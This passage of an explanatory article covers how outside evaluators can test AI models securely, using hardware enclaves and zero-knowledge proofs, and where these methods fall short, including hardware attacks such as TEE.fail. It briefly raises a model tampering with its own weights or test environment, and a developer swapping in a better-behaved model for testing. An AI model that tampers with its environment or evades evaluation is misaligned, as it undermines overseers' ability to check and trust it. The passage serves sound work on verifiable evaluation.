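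The paper also says the system needs less than 5 percent extra computing. This figure comes from a 2023 post by NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and wasn't measured in the pilots. It could well be right for one chip, but it may not hold for a large model spread across many chips, because the enclave would have to encrypt the traffic between them.

### How far to trust an enclave

Trask and colleagues admit several gaps in the Google pilots. Some of the code for running Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so nobody outside Google could fully inspect it or check it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the exact operating system themselves, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

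These gaps all weaken the evaluator's protection more than Google's. The setup was meant to hide the prompts from Google, but Google supplied the model, some of the unreadable code, the cloud and the attestation service. There is no sign that Google misused any of this, and doing so to see one benchmark would have been a strange risk. Still, an evaluator who trusts Google that much needs little more trust to accept a promise not to log the questions. The 2024 pilot was better in this one respect because it ran on the cloud of a company that was neither the developer nor the evaluator.

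The hardware itself has weaknesses. In arguing for enclaves, Trask and colleagues assume that a cloud company would need the chip manufacturer's help to break in. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that works without that help. For under $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address the same way, the researchers could use patterns in the traffic to recover secret keys, including one that signs attestations for Intel's enclaves. With that key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers also bypassed the attestation of NVIDIA's chips.

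This attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out most hackers but not the company that owns the building. Intel and AMD say that their enclaves aren't designed to stop such attacks. In January 2026, other researchers described a flaw in AMD's processors that let whoever controlled the host machine tamper with an enclave using software alone. AMD has released a fix, but users have to check that the cloud company has installed it.

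The enclave's location therefore affects whether the weights or the evaluator's prompts are more at risk. If a developer sent encrypted weights to an enclave in an evaluator's office, the evaluator or a burglar would have the physical access that the 2025 attack requires. If the enclave is in the developer's data centre, the developer has that access and could use it to read the evaluator's prompts. The evaluator can replace exposed prompts, though at considerable expense, but leaked weights can't be recalled, so it makes more sense to test an unreleased model in the developer's data centre or a neutral cloud.

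Size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 such chips, and a server usually holds eight, so the enclave would have to span more than one server. Trask and colleagues leave this to future work. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster might reveal something about the model, even if nobody could read the messages.

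No published pilot has used an enclave to study a model's internals. In principle, the evaluator's code could read activations inside the enclave and send out only a summary. This works better for tests with small results. A list of passes and failures on 1,000 prompts takes up 125 bytes and reveals almost nothing about the weights. For a model with 100 layers, each producing 16,000 activations per token at 2 bytes each, a full record would take up 3.2 megabytes per token, and a sensible developer wouldn't let an evaluator take much of it away.

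An enclave works well when the evaluator knows in advance what to measure. Research on a model's internals tends to be more exploratory, with researchers using each result to decide what to try next. If each new version of their code took 27 minutes to approve, as in 2024, 100 versions would take 45 hours of meetings. Automatically approving certain kinds of code would help, as would practising on an open model first. For now, a supervised researcher on the developer's premises can probably explore a model much faster than one using an enclave.

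Hiding the prompts also makes misuse harder to spot, because the developer can't tell whether an evaluator is testing a variant with reduced safeguards or trying to get its help with a weapon. The developer could limit the number of prompts, approve the evaluator's staff, or have an automatic filter inside the enclave report only how many prompts looked like misuse. But a filter would need the evaluator's agreement and might flag most of the prompts in a legitimate test about weapons.

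Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help with dangerous tests of hacking ability. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic, because the fingerprints they describe come from measuring software as it loads, so something else would have to detect later changes.

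### Proving a result without trusting the hardware

An attestation identifies the software an enclave is running, but it doesn't by itself show that the weights inside are the ones the developer will launch. A developer could upload a better-behaved model for the test, just as it could behind an ordinary interface. Zero-knowledge proofs can tie a test result to a particular set of weights. They let someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true.

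South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system for this. The developer turns the model into a fixed series of mathematical steps and publishes a hash of the weights, which identifies them without revealing them. For each test question, the developer then produces a proof of the following statement:

- Running the weights with this hash on this input gives this output.

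Anyone can check the proof quickly, without special hardware and without seeing the weights. After launch, a customer could challenge the developer to prove that a particular answer came from the tested weights. The developer wouldn't need to prove every answer. If it secretly used a different model for 5 percent of requests, a customer who challenged 100 random answers would have a 99.4 percent chance of detecting the switch.

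Producing the proofs takes the most computation. A language model generates one token at a time, and in this system each token needs its own proof. If one proof took a minute, as a hypothetical example, a test with 1,000 questions and 500-token answers would need 500,000 proofs, or 347 days on one machine. The developer can generate the answers first and produce the proofs later, on many machines at once, so the proofs needn't delay the test. But the total work stays the same, and each proof is harder to produce for a larger model. South and colleagues demonstrated the system on models far smaller than a trillion weights, including a small version of GPT-2's design.

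In South and colleagues' system, the proofs protect the weights and show that the developer hasn't faked the answers, but they reveal the model's general design. The test inputs are also public, and the developer has to run the model on them to make the proofs, so the evaluator can't use the same questions as a secret test afterwards.

For an unreleased frontier model, hosted access is still the practical way to run most deep tests. Enclaves are worth the extra trouble when the questions themselves are secret, as in a private benchmark or a government test of weapons knowledge. A developer could also combine the methods with little overhead by publishing a hash of its weights and having the enclave check the uploaded copy against it. It could then reserve zero-knowledge proofs for occasional challenges on models small enough to make them practical.
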